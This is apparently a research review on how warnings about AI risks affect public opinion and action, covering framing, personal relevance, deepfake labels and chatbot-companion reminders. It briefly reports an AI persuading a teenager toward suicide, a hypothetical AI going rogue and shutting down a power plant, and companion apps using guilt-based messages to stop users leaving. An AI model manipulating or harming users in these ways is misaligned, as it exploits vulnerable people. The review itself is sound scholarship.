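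Support for penalties doesn't seem to depend on the harm being an everyday one. In Toscano and Stone's survey, 70% of voters favoured major fines for a company whose AI persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69% favoured them if an AI went rogue and shut down a power plant. 43% favoured them for incorrect study help, the most ordinary harm on the list. A power plant shutdown is far less severe than extinction, but the result suggests that people will support action against a danger they have never experienced if they can picture it. The Hugging Face account may have worked for the same reason.

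The psychological objections are also weaker than they first appear. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* includes *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, among its examples of successful communication. Trippenbach and colleagues explain that many viewers remembered the Second World War, which made the danger less abstract. But that doesn't explain why reluctance to think about death didn't put those viewers off.

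Finally, some rules are hard to justify without arguing that AI could cause a catastrophe. Worries about cloned voices or lost jobs give people reason to support safety tests or help for displaced workers, but little reason to back an international limit on the most capable systems. A campaign for such a limit has to explain what catastrophe it would prevent.

### Which should come first?

The two sides rely on different kinds of evidence. Existential risk did badly when people compared single short messages and better when an article or a whole talk explained it. These findings can both be true, because readers already understand why losing a job is bad, but loss of control takes some explaining. A one-line petition advertisement should therefore probably start with jobs or children, while a campaigner with ten minutes at a public meeting can go on to discuss catastrophe.

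There is little reason to think that warnings about AI catastrophe compete with warnings about present harms. Clearer Thinking asked people about 16 concerns over AI and found that those who worried about one tended to worry about the others. A single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in their answers. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also found little evidence that warnings of catastrophe make people dismiss present harms. Engagious' script covered both, starting with present harms, but no version reversed the order or left one out.

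An experiment could compare the approaches by randomly assigning people to read about everyday harms, catastrophic risk, both or neither, then giving everyone the same link to email their representative in support of a rule. If 4% of those who read nothing sent the email and a message raised that to 6%, each group would need nearly 1,900 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The four groups together would be larger than the samples Engagious or Trippenbach and colleagues had, and about the size of FrameWorks' three experiments combined.

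## Do people act more when the risk is their own?

Campaigners who lead with jobs or children assume that people respond more to a danger that could affect their own lives. There is good evidence that personal relevance makes people consider a message more carefully, but limited evidence that it makes them more worried. Most of the evidence does not support the claim that it makes them more likely to act.

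### Relevance makes people judge the arguments

In Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, 145 students at the University of Missouri listened to a recording which argued that final-year students should have to pass an exam in their main subject before they could graduate. The researchers varied three things:

- **Relevance.** The change would come the next year, or in ten years, when the students would have left.
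- **Arguments.** The strong version gave evidence, such as a recovery in test scores at universities that had introduced the exam. The weak version relied on opinions and anecdotes, such as a friend of the author's who had taken the exam and now had a prestigious job.
- **Source.** The report came from a commission chaired by a Princeton professor, or from a class at a local high school.

The table shows the students' average attitude to the exam, in standard deviations. Eighteen students who heard no recording averaged −0.18.

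| What students heard | Exam next year | Exam in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments from the commission | +0.64 | +0.40 |
| Strong arguments from the school class | +0.61 | −0.12 |
| Weak arguments from the commission | −0.38 | +0.25 |
| Weak arguments from the school class | −0.58 | −0.64 |

When students might have to sit the exam themselves, strong arguments were more persuasive than weak ones by an average of 1.1, and the source made a difference of only 0.1. When the exam was ten years away, argument strength made a difference of 0.3 and the source 0.7. Personal relevance made weak arguments less persuasive only when they came from the commission, because students with no stake were more willing to trust a respected source.

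Each figure comes from about 18 students, so the pattern is more reliable than any single number. Students recalled about as many arguments whether or not the exam would affect them. Relevance therefore seems to have changed how critically they judged the arguments, not how much they took in. *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, by Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, reports the same pattern for magazine advertisements in which sports celebrities or ordinary citizens endorsed a product.

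A mother who learns that her daughter's voice can be copied from videos is likely to ask whether a code word would really stop a scammer. The personal risk should make her more receptive to a warning that explains that an impostor can't give the word, and may make her less receptive to one that only shows a worried celebrity.

Johnson and Eagly (1989), in *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion*, pooled 38 studies and found that the effect of involvement on persuasion depends on why people care. Where a proposal would affect people's own prospects, as the exam did, relevance made strong arguments more persuasive (d = 0.31) and weak ones less persuasive (d = −0.26). The two nearly cancelled out, leaving an overall effect of 0.02. The result for weak arguments varied considerably between studies.

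People who cared about a subject because of their values were harder to persuade (−0.48 overall), even when the arguments were strong (−0.28). An illustrator who is losing work to image generators may listen closely to a proposal for licensing fees, while one who considers all AI art an insult to human creativity may reject it however good the case for it. Most of the studies on values compared people who already differed, such as members and non-members of a campaign group, so something other than their values may explain part of the gap.

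All of these studies measured students' opinions shortly after the message. They support the claim about careful judgement but can't establish whether anyone acts.

### A danger to society, but less to oneself

A warning has to seem relevant before people will act on it, and people often think that a danger mainly threatens others. In 1980 the psychologist Neil Weinstein reported that American college students, on average, rated their own chances of various misfortunes as lower than their classmates'. Psychologists call this optimistic bias. Weinstein suggested that people think of reasons they will be safe but forget that others have similar reasons. People may also compare themselves with an imagined victim who is unusually careless or gullible.

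An individual who expects to be safer than average may be right. Suppose that 10 translators each have an 80% chance of losing their work to AI, and 90 nurses each have a 5% chance. The average risk is:

(10 × 80% + 90 × 5%) ÷ 100 = 12.5%

All 90 nurses would be correct to think their risk is below average. The group is too optimistic only if its members' estimates of their own risk average less than 12.5%. Counting the people who think their risk is below average is therefore not enough to test for bias.

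For AI, the best recent figures come from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. In it, 40% expected AI to have a negative impact on society over the next 20 years, but only 31% expected one on themselves. The table adds Pew's figures by age.

| Age | Negative for society | Negative for them personally | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
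| 18–29 | 48% | 37% | 11 |
| 30–49 | 39% | 30% | 9 |
| 50–64 | 38% | 28% | 10 |
| 65 and over | 35% | 28% | 7 |
| All adults | 40% | 31% | 9 |

Part of this difference reflects uncertainty rather than optimism. People were more likely to expect a positive impact on themselves than on society (23% against 16%), but they were also more likely to be unsure about the impact on themselves (19% against 13%). Some people seem to have a view of how AI will affect society without knowing how it will affect them.

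The difference doesn't prove that people are biased, because AI could damage elections or schools without much affecting a retired person with no grandchildren. The published percentages also don't show how many individuals were more pessimistic about society than about themselves.

Young adults were the most pessimistic on both questions, though probably not only because of work. In a CBS News poll of 2,064 American adults in May 2026, most people of all ages expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs, but younger people were somewhat less likely to expect this than older people.

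The evidence of misplaced confidence is better for scams. CommBank's Australian respondents were mostly confident they could spot AI-generated scams, but scored below chance when tested. Someone that confident could easily assume a warning about cloned voices is meant for other people.

### Messages written for one person

Health researchers have tried to overcome this by tailoring messages to each person, using facts such as their age, habits or reasons for not acting. *How effective is tailored print communication?* reports that people consistently read and remembered tailored leaflets better than general ones, and found them more relevant or more credible. Six of its eight comparisons also found more change in behaviour.

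The average change is small, however. *Does tailoring matter?* (2007), a meta-analysis of 57 studies with 58,454 participants, found a correlation of 0.074 between receiving tailored print material and changing behaviour. Squaring that gives 0.0055, so tailoring accounted for about half of one per cent of the differences in what people did. In the d units used for other studies, it is:

d = 2 × 0.074 ÷ √(1 − 0.074²) ≈ 0.15

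If about half the people in a study take the recommended action, a correlation of that size means that roughly 54 in 100 take it with the tailored message and 46 in 100 without it. Figures from breast cancer screening are similar. *Addressing Cancer Screening Disparities in Little Haiti, Miami, USA* summarises a 2010 meta-analysis by Krebs and colleagues, which found that 56% of women who received computer-tailored messages kept up regular mammograms, compared with 50% of those who did not. For a health service that writes to 100,000 women, that difference would mean 6,000 more screenings, a worthwhile gain, especially if a computer writes the letters.

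Even this small effect may depend partly on what the comparison group received. In *A systematic review of three approaches for constructing physical activity messages*, tailored messages led to significantly more exercise in all six studies where the other group received nothing about exercise, but in only one of the six where it received a general exercise message. Three of the other five favored tailored messages, but not significantly. Much of the benefit may therefore come from receiving any advice at all. A tailored message also tends to contain better advice, because it can address the particular obstacle stopping someone from acting, so its effect isn't due to relevance alone.

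### What people do with their own genetic risk

Hollands, French and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour*, reviewed 18 controlled trials of a very personal kind of message, an estimate of disease risk from someone's own DNA. They found little support for some researchers' expectation that such estimates would be unusually motivating, or for others' fear that people would think they could not avoid the disease and give up trying.

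| Behaviour | Trials | People | Effect of the genetic estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping smoking | 6 | 2,663 | Odds ratio 0.92 | 0.63 to 1.35 |
| Healthier diet | 7 | 1,784 | d = 0.12 | 0.00 to 0.24 |
| More physical activity | 6 | 1,704 | d = −0.03 | −0.14 to 0.07 |
| Attending screening or a support programme | 2 | 891 | d = −0.04 | −0.20 to 0.11 |

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no effect. If 20% of smokers would have quit anyway, an odds ratio of 0.92 means that about 19% quit after receiving their genetic results, with a confidence interval of 14% to 25%. The smoking trials therefore can't rule out a useful benefit, but they give no reason to expect one. The risk estimates also had no detectable effect on anxiety or motivation to change, although few trials measured these. That counts against the claim that personal information reliably makes people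 more worried.

These averages combine people who received bad news with people who received good news, and the two groups might have reacted in opposite ways. Hollands and colleagues compared them. People with the risky gene were clearly more likely to act in only one of six comparisons, which came from a single study of 162 people and measured whether they took medication or vitamins against Alzheimer's disease.

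Only four of the 18 trials were at low risk of bias, and most relied on people's own reports of what they did. A separate review of heart disease and diabetes, *The effect of communicating the genetic risk of cardiometabolic disorders on motivation*, included two further trials and also found no improvement in diet or exercise.

### How people can be persuaded without changing

The students in Missouri were judging a proposal most had probably never thought about, so a good argument could change their minds. A smoker, by contrast, already knows smoking is dangerous. A DNA test tells him the danger is somewhat larger or smaller than he thought, but it gives him no new way to quit and doesn't reduce his craving. In Rogers's protection motivation theory, the test might raise his perceived vulnerability without changing his self-efficacy or the response cost.

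The sizes of the effects are also roughly compatible. If opinions carry over into behaviour at the rate that Webb and Sheeran found for intentions (about 0.55), the 0.31 that Johnson and Eagly found for relevant messages with strong arguments becomes:

0.31 × 0.55 ≈ 0.17

That is close to the 0.15 for tailored messages. The match is partly coincidental, because opinions are less closely tied to behaviour than intentions are. But it shows that relevance can clearly affect what people think while changing what they do only slightly. Johnson and Eagly's results give no reason to expect even that small change when a personal message contains no good argument for the precaution.

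Most of the genetic trials concerned habits that people have to keep up, such as diet. Agreeing on a code word takes one conversation, so personal relevance might have more effect on whether people do it. But the large trial of bowel cancer screening in Hollands and colleagues' review also found no effect on attendance, which does not require keeping up a habit either.

The letters US postal inspectors sent to victims of mail fraud are a more encouraging example, because they reduced responses to later scams. They combined advice with a personal fact, that the recipient had already paid a scammer. The trial can't show how much each part contributed, but a charity could still use both. One message could tell a grandfather that the videos of his grandson are public and advise him to hang up and ring the boy's own number.

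### Warnings about everybody's jobs

Most adults have a job or want one, so AI's personal relevance should be easiest to establish when the subject is work. Yet the largest experiment on AI and jobs gave participants no information about their own jobs. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some read an invented politician's statement about AI and automation, which was optimistic (higher productivity and new jobs), pessimistic (fewer jobs and worse conditions) or a balance of the two. Each statement also included promises of matching policies. A control group read no statement.

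The table shows changes in percentage points compared with the control group.

| Outcome | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene (64% in the control group) | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses when giving reasons | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign a petition (45% in the control group) | −3.0 | −3.5 | No clear change |

The pessimistic statement increased demand for government action, but none of the statements changed how likely people thought they were to lose their own job to AI or automation. Battiston and colleagues conclude that people were thinking more about the effect on society than about their own position.

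The claim in the paper's subtitle, that politicising AI reduces people's readiness to mobilise, holds for the optimistic and balanced statements but not for the pessimistic one, which is the closest to a campaign warning. People who read the pessimistic statement were more likely to want politicians to act but no more willing to sign a petition themselves. A smaller follow-up survey two months later found no remaining effect on policy preferences.

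The experiment also gives a rare measure of the gap between intention and behaviour for a collective precaution on AI. Across all groups, almost 43% of people said they would sign one of three real Change.org petitions. Only around 3% did, or about one in 14 of those who had said they would. Some people may have lost interest by the time they reached the link, which came at the end of the survey. Battiston and colleagues couldn't match signatures to statements, so they couldn't tell whether the pessimistic readers signed more often than the others.

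### Using AI without feeling threatened by it

Watching AI do office work might seem more alarming than reading a politician's statement about it. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, tested this in July 2023 with 1,041 working-age adults in Britain who already had ChatGPT accounts. Participants had to improve an email about a workplace dispute, judge how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answer questions about a complicated passage. The researchers encouraged a randomly chosen half to use ChatGPT and told the other half not to.

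People who used ChatGPT were, on average, no more likely to think that AI would replace them within five years, or that they would lose their job to someone with better technical skills. They were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some of its uses. But they were more supportive of government-funded training, and somewhat more supportive of guaranteed jobs and unemployment benefits.

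Haslberger and colleagues suggest that users expected to benefit themselves but worried about less fortunate workers. This explanation fits the results, but they did not register it beforehand. They had predicted that using ChatGPT would make people more afraid for their jobs. Few workplaces had adopted such tools at the time, and people who open an account early may be unusually confident about technology.

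The average also hides differences between groups. After using ChatGPT, the share who feared losing their job to someone more skilled with technology rose from 6% to 14% among people without a degree, but fell from 13% to 7% among women. With several groups and several questions, a few such differences could arise by chance, but the average doesn't rule out that some people felt threatened.

Battiston and colleagues describe a closer test of personal relevance, a 2025 experiment by Anelli and colleagues in which workers watched videos of language models performing the most common core task in their occupation. The videos changed support for restrictive measures, such as a tax on automation and regulation of AI, but not for ordinary redistribution. A threat to people's own work may also lead them to retrain instead of pressing for rules, as Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups suggested.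 Neither the three-country experiment nor the British one measured whether people planned to retrain.

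## Can warnings about AI do harm?

A warning that doesn't lead people to take precautions can still do harm. It can add to overload or frighten some people into denial. It might also lead people to disbelieve a genuine video, ignore a genuine call or feel more alone.

### Doubting what is true

Many warnings about deepfakes state only that such videos exist and look convincing. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) tested this kind of warning in two online experiments with Americans, reported in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*. Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw a notice above a video stating that deepfakes worried computer scientists because they can make people appear to say things they never said. The notice did not indicate whether the video below it was fake.

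In the first experiment, 1,396 people watched an actor play a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. About half saw the real recording, and the rest saw a deepfake with the same script. In the second experiment, 1,925 people who knew that Mitt Romney was a Republican all watched genuine footage from 2002 in which he promised to protect a woman's right to choose, an unusual position for his party.

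A warning might help viewers tell real videos from fake ones, or it might only make them doubt every video. Researchers can tell which by counting hits (fake videos that viewers call fake) and false alarms (real videos that viewers call fake). Better judgement widens the gap between the two, whereas general doubt raises both together. The first two rows below come from the experiments, and the third is invented to show what success would look like.

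| Warning | Hits | False alarms | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.2% | 24.2% | 0 |
| Notice about deepfakes | 35.4% | 34.6% | 0.8 |
| A notice that improved judgement | 35% | 15% | 20 |

The hits were measured on the essential-oils deepfake and the false alarms on the Romney footage, so the comparison is rough. The first experiment allows a fairer comparison because the deepfake and the real recording had the same script. In it, the notice raised suspicion of the deepfake by 0.5 points on a 7-point scale and suspicion of the real recording by 0.73. The difference between the two increases could be due to chance, but nothing suggests that the notice made anyone better at telling real from fake.

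General doubt does most damage when fakes are rare. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 political videos are deepfakes. At the rates in the table, the notice would lead a viewer to recognise about one more fake and to reject about 103 more real videos:

10 × (0.354 − 0.242) ≈ 1

990 × (0.346 − 0.242) ≈ 103

If half the videos were fake, the notice would produce 56 more hits and 52 more false alarms, which is still hardly an improvement.

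The doubt also affected what people believed about Romney. Those who saw the notice were 14.1 percentage points less likely to say that he had ever supported abortion access, even though they had just watched him do so.

Similar mistakes happen outside experiments. Ternovski and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania case in which police accused a woman of faking a video of teenage cheerleaders vaping. The arresting officer had relied on his "naked eye", and forensic experts later found no sign of manipulation. Politicians can exploit such doubt by dismissing an embarrassing recording as a deepfake, an advantage that *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* calls the "liar's dividend".

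The effect may be weaker in ordinary life, where people usually hear about deepfakes long before they see a particular video. The notice appeared directly above the clip, and neither experiment measured how long the suspicion lasted. Ternovski and colleagues tested only an alarming message, and they caution that other kinds of information about deepfakes may not have the same effect.

### Labels that only half work

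A platform could avoid spreading general doubt by putting warnings only on videos it knows to be fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether viewers disregard a video after such a warning. In their second experiment, Americans watched what looked like secret footage of an invented local official admitting that he had taken a bribe. Some saw a real recording of an actor and others saw a deepfake. Before watching, they received no warning, a generic warning that deepfakes exist, or a specific warning that this video was a deepfake. The table shows the share who judged the official guilty because of the video.

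| Warning | Deepfake | Real recording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 89.7% |
| Generic | 62.5% | 82.1% |
| Specific | 47.1% | 65.8% |

A comparison group saw a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the confession, and 10.4% of them judged him guilty. The deepfake raised the share who judged him guilty by about 76 percentage points without a warning and 37 with a specific one, so the specific warning removed roughly half of the deepfake's influence.

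Each group had only 34 to 48 people, but two further experiments gave similar results. Despite a specific warning, 53.3% of people relied on the deepfake in one experiment and 56.0% did in the other, which used a vegan influencer's confession that she had eaten meat. Many of these people believed the warning. In the first experiment, 28 of the 52 viewers who agreed that the video was fake still used it to conclude that Carter was guilty.

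That looks irrational, since a fake confession isn't evidence of anything. But Carter and his story were fictional, so some participants may have treated his confession as part of the plot. Clark and Lewandowsky found no sign of this in participants' written explanations, though they can't rule it out.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in two much larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness named a local politician as the driver. A specific warning made them less sure of the politician's guilt, but they remained more sure than people who had seen no video.

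Discrediting the witness didn't make the warning work better. Viewers who read the warning and heard a voiceover introduce her as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions were still influenced by the video about half as much as viewers who had no warning and saw a respected doctor as the witness. Drawing on research on misinformation, Spearing and colleagues suggest that the accusation keeps its influence because people want to know who was driving and have no other answer. If so, a correction that offered another explanation of the crash might work better.

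PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes experiments in the United States and the Netherlands in which deepfakes damaged politicians' reputations even when viewers realised that the videos were fake. Accurate labels reduced the harm but did not eliminate it. The danger is that a platform might leave a damaging video online because it carries a label.

An inaccurate label can do direct harm. When Clark and Lewandowsky put the specific warning on the real recording of Carter, the share of participants who judged him guilty from it fell from 89.7% to 65.8%. Someone who persuaded a platform to flag a genuine confession could make people less likely to believe it.

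Their generic warning did not make viewers more likely to think that the video was fake, which conflicts with Ternovski and colleagues' result. But it did make them less sure that Carter was guilty, even when the recording was real. Viewers may have grown wary of relying on video without deciding that this one was false. The groups were too small to settle the disagreement between the studies, but both give reason to avoid warnings that mention deepfakes only in general terms.

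### Labels on AI-written news

Some labels tell readers how content was made, whether or not it is misleading. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, tested one in mid-2024 on a random sample of 3,861 British adults. Everyone read an article about universal basic income that looked like a BBC web page. For half of them, the article ended with a small "AI" icon and a sentence naming ChatGPT as the author.

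| Outcome | Scale | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived accuracy of the article | 1 to 5 | −0.16 |
| Interest in learning more about the policy | 1 to 4 | −0.10 |
| Support for the policy | 1 to 5 | −0.02, not significant |
| Concern about misinformation in online news | 1 to 5 | −0.01, not significant |

The label slightly reduced readers' trust in the article, even though the text was the same, but it did not reduce their trust in online news in general. The sample was large enough to make that second finding informative. The p-value of 0.742 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.10 to +0.07, so any increase in general concern was probably tiny.

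This is reassuring about a single label on a single article, but it doesn't show what happens in a feed where only some items have labels. Research on false headlines has found an "implied truth effect", in which readers assume that an item without a warning is accurate. If readers treat AI labels the same way, an unlabelled fake could seem more credible because other items around it are labelled.

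### Calls that people should have answered

People can also protect themselves from cloned voices by not answering the phone. *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues, 2025) describes six focus groups in which 37 people aged 70 to 94 discussed such scams at an independent living facility in the northeastern United States. Many had younger relatives who told them to avoid unknown callers. One participant's grandson had advised that "if it's that important, they'll leave a message."

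Ignoring every unknown caller helped keep scammers away, but participants said it had also led them to miss important information, including urgent medical notifications. Hospitals often call from numbers patients haven't saved, and a voicemail doesn't help if the patient hears it after the appointment.

A few focus groups can't show how often this avoidance happens, whether it harmed anyone's health, or how much of it is due to AI. AARP's survey suggests that most adults already screen calls from strangers, and warnings about cloned voices may strengthen a habit they formed because of ordinary nuisance calls. Even so, judging a campaign only by the scams it prevented would overlook the downside of missed calls.

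### Reminding people that a chatbot isn't human

Lawmakers worry that people who talk to chatbots for company will become dependent on them. New York requires companion chatbots to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human, according to MSUToday (2026). California requires operators to give users they know to be minors a reminder at the same interval and to suggest a break, according to the wording quoted in PPC Land's *California law requires AI to tell you it’s AI*.

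In an opinion paper in February 2026, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo criticised rules that require reminding users they are talking to a chatbot. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* sets out their argument that users who seek out a companion chatbot already know what it is, and that many confide in it because a machine won't judge them or gossip. Confiding deepens their attachment, so a reminder could strengthen the bond it is meant to weaken. It could also distress isolated people by drawing attention to their lack of human company. The researchers fear that in the most extreme case it could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

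Users' accounts support parts of this argument. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) found that people attached emotional significance to conversations with AI despite knowing they were artificial. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), one user described wanting to chat when feeling low, remembering that the bot was fictitious, and ending up lonelier. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) was sad to be confiding in an AI because it felt like having "no one else".

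But these people had the painful thought without an official reminder. Their accounts are evidence that the thought can hurt, not that a notice every three hours would make it more frequent. The two objections also conflict. If users always keep in mind that the chatbot is a machine, a reminder adds little and should rarely upset them. It can do harm only if they sometimes stop thinking about this, in which case it might also help.

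The best evidence for the lawmakers' reasoning comes from *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), which randomly assigned people to chat with the chatbot Replika or play word games. The trial involved 183 people and lasted 21 days, according to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Chatting had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. However, people who wanted more social contact tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their dealings with other people.

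A reminder that made the chatbot seem less human might therefore reduce the chatbot's influence. The trial supports this only indirectly, because it did not randomly assign how human the chatbot seemed, and people who are quick to see a machine as human may differ in other ways. A larger effect on someone's social life is also not necessarily bad.

The advice to take a break rests on a different argument. The same summary describes an audit of six companion apps, five of which used manipulative messages, such as appeals to guilt, when users tried to say goodbye. These messages kept people chatting longer. A prompt to stop could counteract them without mentioning what the chatbot is.

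No experiment seems to have tested the reminders themselves. Researchers could randomly assign adult users to see a suggestion to take a break, a statement that the chatbot isn't human, both or neither, with safeguards for anyone at risk of suicide. They could compare loneliness and time spent chatting after several weeks. Until such an experiment is done, the suggestion to take a break is easier to defend than the statement, which relies on the doubtful assumption that users have forgotten they are talking to a machine.

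### Advice with fewer side effects

Campaigners can reduce false alarms, or limit the harm they do, by asking people to check a particular request instead of distrusting a whole medium. The examples below are invented.

| Advice to distrust a medium | Advice to check a request |
|---|---|
| "You can no longer trust a voice on the phone." | "If a relative rings to ask for money, hang up and ring their usual number." |
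| "Any video could be a deepfake." | "Before you invest because of a video, look the firm up on the regulator's register." |
| "Don't answer numbers you don't know." | "Let unknown callers leave a message, play it straight away, and ring your clinic on the number in its letters." |

If a mother rings her daughter back to check a call that turns out to be genuine, she loses a minute, but a voter who rejects a genuine video ends up misinformed. Checking a request also doesn't require people to spot a fake, which they do badly even when they are looking for one. Hedrih (2024), in *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings*, reports that only 21.6% of participants in a British experiment could pick out the deepfake from five videos, when guessing would give 20%.

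The approach also delays help for a relative in real trouble, and some of LaRubbio and colleagues' participants pointed out that calling back fails if nobody answers. Asking the caller a personal question can work instead. When a caller claimed to be one participant's grandson, she said she had three grandsons and asked which one he was, and he hung up.

Nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of advice by counting both the scams they stopped and the genuine requests they blocked. The nearest test is the Ugandan audio game, which taught players to make such checks and reduced their losses to fraud. Lower losses alone can't show whether players also turned away honest callers.

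Researchers have tested some other designs more directly:

- **Teaching people what to look for.** The brief training on Social Security scams helped people without making them distrust real messages. In The Conway Daily Sun, a researcher reports that written information and interactive games both helped people to spot political deepfakes. Such lessons will need updating as the fakes improve.
- **Warning about one video.** In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, a specific warning was much better than a generic one at convincing people that a deepfake was fake. Its advantage in reducing belief in Carter's guilt was less clear, and it depends on the label being correct.
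- **Explaining AI before labelling it.** Half of Wang and colleagues' participants first read a short, neutral account of how news outlets use generative AI. The label then lowered perceived accuracy by only about 0.08 points, compared with about 0.24 among the rest. The researchers had predicted the opposite, so the result needs repeating.

Proposals for chatbot reminders conflict. Tech Policy Press' *Why simple bot transparency won't protect users* suggests that lawmakers consider limiting periodic reminders to emotional or intimate conversations. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo suspect that reminders would do the most harm in those conversations. North Carolina's proposed law would instead have users acknowledge what the chatbot is when they consent, which would at least avoid interrupting someone in distress.

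## What moves people who have no personal stake in AI risk?

Some of the harms that campaigns warn about can't affect everyone directly. A retired bus driver has no job to lose to AI, a couple without children have no teenager who might confide in a chatbot, and someone who never uses chatbots can't type a secret into one. These people have little use for advice on protecting themselves. Campaigners for safety rules still want their support, because the people most exposed to any one harm are usually a minority of voters.

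### Who has nothing to lose?

People who seem to have no stake in a harm often have one through somebody else.

| Harm | Who seems to have no stake | How it could still affect them |
|---|---|---|
| Job losses | A retiree | A daughter who loses her job may need money |
| Chatbots that harm children | Someone without children | A niece may come to depend on one |
| Leaks of data typed into chatbots | Someone who never uses them | A doctor or employer may paste in their records |
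| Scam calls in a relative's cloned voice | Someone with no close family | A caller may imitate a friend or a boss |

Researchers who measured personal stake only by asking "Do you have children?" would count a devoted aunt as having none. If she responded strongly to a message about chatbots, she might be concerned for her niece rather than for children in general.

People can also have a stake in the precaution. Age checks on chatbots, for example, would inconvenience a childless accountant who uses a chatbot every day, and he would gain little from them.

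### Does anyone lack a stake in a catastrophe?

Everyone has a personal stake in the risk that AI causes human extinction. A 90-year-old would lose fewer years than a child, but she may care deeply about her grandchildren's future. Yet many people who say they worry about losing control of AI don't treat it as a priority. In the five-country survey behind *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, people ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

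The psychologist William Crano's vested interest theory helps explain this. In the theory, people have a vested interest when they stand to gain or lose from the outcome of an action their opinion calls for. Crano and Prislin (1995), in *Components of Vested Interest and Attitude-Behavior Consistency*, propose that such a stake makes people more likely to act on their opinions, but that other conditions can weaken its effect. The table lists the theory's five components and illustrates them with an invented voter's thoughts about an AI catastrophe.

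| Component | What it means | The voter's thought |
|---|---|---|
| Stake | How much the person could gain or lose | "I could die." |
| Salience | Whether the stake comes to mind when there is a chance to act | "I was thinking about the rent." |
| Certainty | How sure the person is that the consequences will follow | "Even the experts disagree." |
| Immediacy | How soon the consequences would come | "It won't be this year." |
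| Self-efficacy | Whether the person feels able to do what is needed | "What difference would my letter make?" |

This voter already has as large a stake as anyone can have, so telling her again that AI could kill her would add nothing to it. She is weak on the other four components. News of a real incident, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, might make the danger seem more certain and immediate, but it wouldn't tell her what to do.

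The evidence for the separate components is only partial. Martinez Gonzalez and Reynolds-Tylus (2021), in *Attitude-intention consistency in the context of energy and water conservation*, surveyed 432 people about saving either energy or water. For water, the link between people's attitudes and their intentions depended on immediacy and self-efficacy. Salience was associated with stronger intentions to save both energy and water. The survey measured intentions at one time, so it can't show that making a shortage seem more immediate would lead anyone to use less water.

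The voter's doubt about her letter is also partly justified. Suppose that it has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a safety rule passed, and that the rule would lower everyone's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by one percentage point. The letter then lowers her own risk by:

1/1,000,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000,000

If she expects to live another 40 years, that is worth about 13 seconds of life to her, much less than the letter takes to write. But the rule would protect about 340 million Americans, so the letter would save 3.4 lives on average. The probabilities are invented, but the contrast applies to most collective precautions. Even people with a lot to lose gain very little for themselves from their own letter or signature, so a campaign for a safety rule depends partly on concern for others, whoever its audience is.

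### Students and the drinking age

People don't make this calculation in practice, and a personal stake can lead them to join a collective effort. In 1978, Michigan voted on whether to raise the legal drinking age to 21. Most students opposed the change, including many who were too old to be affected. John Sivacek and Crano asked students to help defeat the proposal by phoning voters.

Students with similar opinions differed greatly in their willingness to act. Roughly half of those who would have had to wait longest for a legal drink volunteered, compared with about a quarter of those with a shorter wait and about one in eight of those who would not have been affected.

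Age may explain some of the difference, since older students could have had less free time or fewer friends in the campaign. The researchers also counted offers to help, and some who offered might never have made a call. In a second study, about a proposed exam for final-year students, students who expected to be affected were also more willing to work against it.

People without a stake were less likely to volunteer, but they can still matter to a campaign because there are often many more of them. Suppose AI threatens the work of 1,000 translators in a city, and 9,000 of their neighbours share their opinion of it. At the rates in the drinking-age study, 500 translators and 1,125 neighbours would volunteer. Few campaigns could expect rates that high, but the neighbours would still supply most of the volunteers if both rates fell by the same proportion.

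### Do opinions follow self-interest?

Political scientists have found surprisingly little connection between people's personal stake in a policy and their opinion of it. Sears, Hensler and Speer (1979), in *Whites' Opposition to “Busing”*, studied white Americans' views on sending children to schools outside their neighbourhood to reduce racial segregation. Parents whose own children might have to travel were not reliably more opposed than others. Racial attitudes and general conservatism predicted opposition much better.

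Sears, Lau and colleagues (1980), in *Self-Interest vs. Symbolic Politics in Policy Attitudes and Presidential Voting*, extended the comparison to unemployment, national health insurance, and law and order. Self-interest had very little effect on policy preferences or voting. Symbolic attitudes, as they call them, such as party loyalty and ideology, mattered far more. On this evidence, an unemployed person's view of unemployment policy depends more on whether they are liberal or conservative than on being out of work.

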